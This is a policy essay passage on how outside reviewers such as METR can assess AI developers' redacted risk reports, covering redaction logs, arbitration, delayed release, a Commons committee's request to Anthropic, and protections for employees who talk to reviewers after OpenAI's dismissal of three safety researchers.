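Redaction logs have a long history in American courts. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), an agency that withholds documents in a Freedom of Information case has usually had to list them and justify each omission. METR's table of missing evidence is a rough version of such a list. Even a vague log can let readers see if nearly all the cuts fall in passages that criticise the company, without revealing what those passages contained.

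A short statement from a reviewer can usefully tell readers whether redacted information matters to a report's conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A reviewer can make the same kind of statement about a company's own report if it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic gave METR both drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR commented on the company's decisions about what to cut.

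However, a company can keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on in its February 2026 report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A binding scheme should require the reviewer's statement to cover all the evidence behind a claim, including anything the company left out of the report.

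A neutral arbiter would settle disputes over individual passages. The arbiter could ask each side for its preferred version of a passage and choose one without changing it. Under this rule, known as final-offer arbitration, a company that demands absurd cuts is likely to lose, and so is a reviewer that refuses reasonable ones. Using the figures from the worked example, adding an arbiter as reliable as an insider raises the yearly risk of a leak by only about 0.01 percentage points. But the arbiter would need to know what rivals already know, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers or used to.

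**Delayed release** is the only one of the five that eventually lets everybody examine the evidence. If a training method loses half its value every six months, Anthropic could release most of METR's missing evidence in November 2027, when a quarter of its value would remain. If AI research now moves twice as fast, secrets may also lose their value twice as fast, and a six-month delay would have the same effect. But faster research also shortens the time in which the evidence could influence a decision, so delay mainly helps people who want to learn from past reviews. It is also unsuitable for details that remain hazardous.

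A committee of the British House of Commons is now trying to get the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for it, and the company declined on 4 December because publication could help other developers. That day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again for a confidential copy, to be sent by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence.

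Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason applies to publication, not to confidential disclosure. But Anthropic has a precedent to worry about. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an app developer that was suing the company, although a California court had sealed them, and published about 250 pages within weeks. A parliamentary committee decides for itself what to publish, whereas a statute can bind a regulator to secrecy, with penalties for officials who break it. A regulator is therefore the safer recipient, provided the law also requires it to report to Parliament on what it has read.

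### Employees who talk to reviewers

Outside reviewers need employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

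The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

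Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR can still send it a file the company has not cleared, or use a private account the company cannot protect. A company can also apply a vague rule on sensitive information more strictly to people whose views it dislikes. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, how they shared it, and what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time.

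A binding scheme should settle those rules before a dispute arises. The statute could set up an encrypted channel to the reviewer and treat anything an employee sends through it as authorised, including trade secrets relevant to the review. A company could still discipline someone who sent the same file from a personal email account. The company would have to notify the regulator before dismissing anyone who had recently dealt with the reviewer, and an independent official could then read the messages and decide whether the stated reason for the dismissal was genuine. The channel would need its own deletion rule, because the company would have at least as much interest as a thief in reading employees' private warnings.
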